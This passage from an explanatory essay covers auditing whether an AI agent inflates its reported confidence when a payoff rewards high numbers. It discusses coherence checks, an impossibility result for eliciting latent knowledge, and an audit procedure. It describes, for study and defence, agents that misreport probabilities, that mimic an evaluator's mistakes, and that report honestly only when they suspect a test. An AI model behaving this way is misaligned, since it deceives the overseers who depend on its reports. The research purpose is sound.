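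Smolin and Wilder set the scale of $z$ by the stated probability, so an inflated report would make the switching point too high. If A believes 0.33 but reports 0.48, it appears to reject a bet until its probability reaches 0.48. But an honest agent that dislikes betting would also have a high switching point.

The team can tell these two agents apart by also offering bets that the patch will fail. If A adds 0.15 to every report but bets according to its belief, it accepts this bet whenever it believes the patch has less than a 0.67 chance of passing, which is whenever it reports less than 0.82. Judging by its reports, A seems to need only a 0.18 chance of failure to accept, when it actually needs 0.33. An inflating agent therefore looks too reluctant to bet on the patch and too eager to bet against it, while a cautious agent is reluctant to do either.

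This comparison requires A to adopt the odds it is given, and A may not do so. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study by Yamin and others, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting those a user specifies.

### Whether forecasts obey the laws of probability

If a set of reports expresses a single coherent belief, the probabilities should follow the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten such requirements. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add to one, and the probability of $P$ times that of $Q$ given $P$ should equal the probability of both. None of the checks requires knowing the outcome, so a team can use them on questions that won't resolve for years.

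Paleka and colleagues measure each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They count a violation if it is at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites in more than half of cases.

Some checks predict accuracy better than others. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the forecasters' squared error. For violations of the rule for opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions made from news articles. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, and the rule requires the product to equal the 0.5 given for both events happening.

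More recent models still violate the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. If these probabilities are used as prices for bets that pay 1, a trader who buys a third of a bet on each separate range and sells a third of a bet on the combined range makes 0.011 whatever the return is. The least coherent model's violations were about a hundred times as large as the most coherent model's, and adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make violations ten times worse.

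Coherence also depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models mostly obey the basic laws of probability within one conversation but often break them across separate conversations. An auditor should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, where a model can't adjust its new answers to match its old ones.

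Coherence checks catch some forms of exaggeration. Suppose A doubles the log-odds of every belief. If it believes an event has a probability of 0.6, it reports 0.69 for the event and 0.31 for its opposite, which still add to one. But if A thinks a bug has one of three equally likely causes, it reports 0.2 for each, and these add to only 0.6. An agent can still pass every check by inventing a false probability for each cause and keeping the total at one, so coherence is not evidence that an agent believes its reports.

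### Why good feedback can't guarantee honesty

A team might hope to avoid measuring beliefs by rewarding correct answers until the model becomes honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this can't guarantee honesty about facts that developers are unable to observe. The argument runs as follows:

1. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely.
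2. Developers can't see the agent's beliefs or some of the facts they ask about, so they reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess.
3. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training cases but would make some elsewhere.
4. On the training cases, an agent that gives its own best guess therefore earns the same reward as one that predicts what the evaluator will say.
5. The training method selects agents only by how well they perform on the training cases, so it may produce any agent that performs optimally there.

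Training may therefore produce the agent that predicts the evaluator, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Suppose the team's tests catch every fault in the training patches but miss a timing fault that A notices in a later patch. If A is honest, it answers "broken", but if it is an evaluation simulator, it answers "works".

The situation is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. The agent then earns more reward by reproducing those mistakes than by being honest, so under the theorem's assumptions every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator.

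Friedl and colleagues study assertions rather than probabilities. An agent can honestly say "works" whether it believes 0.6 or 0.99, but a coordinator that combines forecasts needs to distinguish the two. A proper score elicits the probability by rewarding each report, whereas Friedl and colleagues want training to produce an agent that stays honest when no reward follows.

Even so, their argument seems to carry over to probabilities. Suppose A believes that the patch with the timing fault has a 0.1 chance of working and a 0.95 chance of passing the tests. If the tests were always right in training, these two probabilities were always equal during training, so A's proper score was the same whichever one it reported.

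The theorem still leaves several ways forward. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. A method that also uses readings of the model's internal states can distinguish between agents that behave identically, so the fifth premise doesn't apply to it.

Developers can also observe more facts. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had to infer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A team can likewise plant faults that its usual tests miss and check whether A reports them. If A recognizes a planted fault in its reasoning but still reports a high chance that the patch works, it is probably predicting the test results.

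### An audit

Together, these methods suggest a procedure for checking whether a payoff distorts an agent's reports:

1. *Elicit a neutral report.* Let A reason about a patch, then ask for its probability several times from the same reasoning text, with nothing at stake. This gives a baseline and shows how much the answers vary by themselves.
2. *Change only the payoff.* Starting from the same text, tell A in some runs that high reports win a review slot and in others that low reports do. In the remaining runs, describe a payoff of similar length and tone that doesn't depend on the report. This works like the neutral control of Zhou and colleagues, but it also allows for the effect of adding text.
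3. *Measure the shift.* Subtract the average report under the irrelevant payoff from the average under each of the other two. If the average is 0.62 at baseline, 0.66 with the irrelevant payoff and 0.84 when high reports win, the payoff raised the reports by 0.18, not 0.22.
4. *Check outcomes on a sample.* Choose patches at random, without regard to the reports, and test them. Then compare the squared errors of the neutral reports and the reports given under each payoff.
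5. *Compare choices with statements.* In separate runs, with and without the selection benefit, offer A bets on the patch passing and on its failing.

If the difference between two reports on the same patch has a standard deviation of 0.25, a sample of 200 patches has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.05.

| Result | What it shows | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
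| Reports rise when high numbers win and fall when low numbers win | The payoff affects the reports | Deliberate misreporting, treating the payoff as an instruction, and a real change of belief |
| Reports don't move | A doesn't respond to this payoff as described | Honesty, disbelief in the payoff, suspicion of a test, and inflation that is already in the baseline |
| Reports rise but bets stay the same | The stated number no longer matches the probability behind A's choices, which is strong evidence of inflation | Inflation and a habit of treating the two kinds of question differently |
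| Reports and bets rise together | A's choices agree with its statements | A changed belief and a consistent pretense |
| Neutral reports predict outcomes better | The payoff made the reports less accurate | An honest baseline and a trained habit that happens to be well calibrated |

Bets should not affect who gets a slot, and A should know this. Otherwise A has a reason to bet in line with an inflated report. The team can also ask for the probability again under a squared-error score. When Yamin and colleagues did this, three of their four models changed their reports about as much as when the same prompt was repeated, while Llama 4 Scout changed its reports considerably more. Their prompts offered no benefit for high numbers, so this shows only whether the wording of the question matters.

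A team may want to try the audit first on a model it has trained to overstate its confidence. Success there might not carry over to ordinary agents, because the specially trained model may be unusually easy to catch. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models with narrow extra training often contradicted themselves when researchers repeated a question, while frontier models rarely did.

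### Models that suspect a test

An agent that recognizes an audit can report honestly during it and inflate its confidence afterwards. Suspecting a test might not change an agent's reports, but if it does, the audit may miss most of the inflation. Suppose A adds 0.2 to its reports when it doesn't suspect a test and reports honestly when it does. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of the audit's cases, the average shift in the audit is 0.01. With the same variation as before, the team would need about 4,900 patches, instead of 200, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift. Checking the agent's written reasoning for suspicion helps only if the agent writes its suspicion down.

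Running the comparison during real work is better. For a random subset of tasks, the coordinator can tell the agents beforehand that it will ignore their reports when it assigns review slots. The patches and benefits are then real, so agents have no artificial scenario to recognize. They might still guess why the rule varies, and the team loses the benefit of their reports on those tasks.
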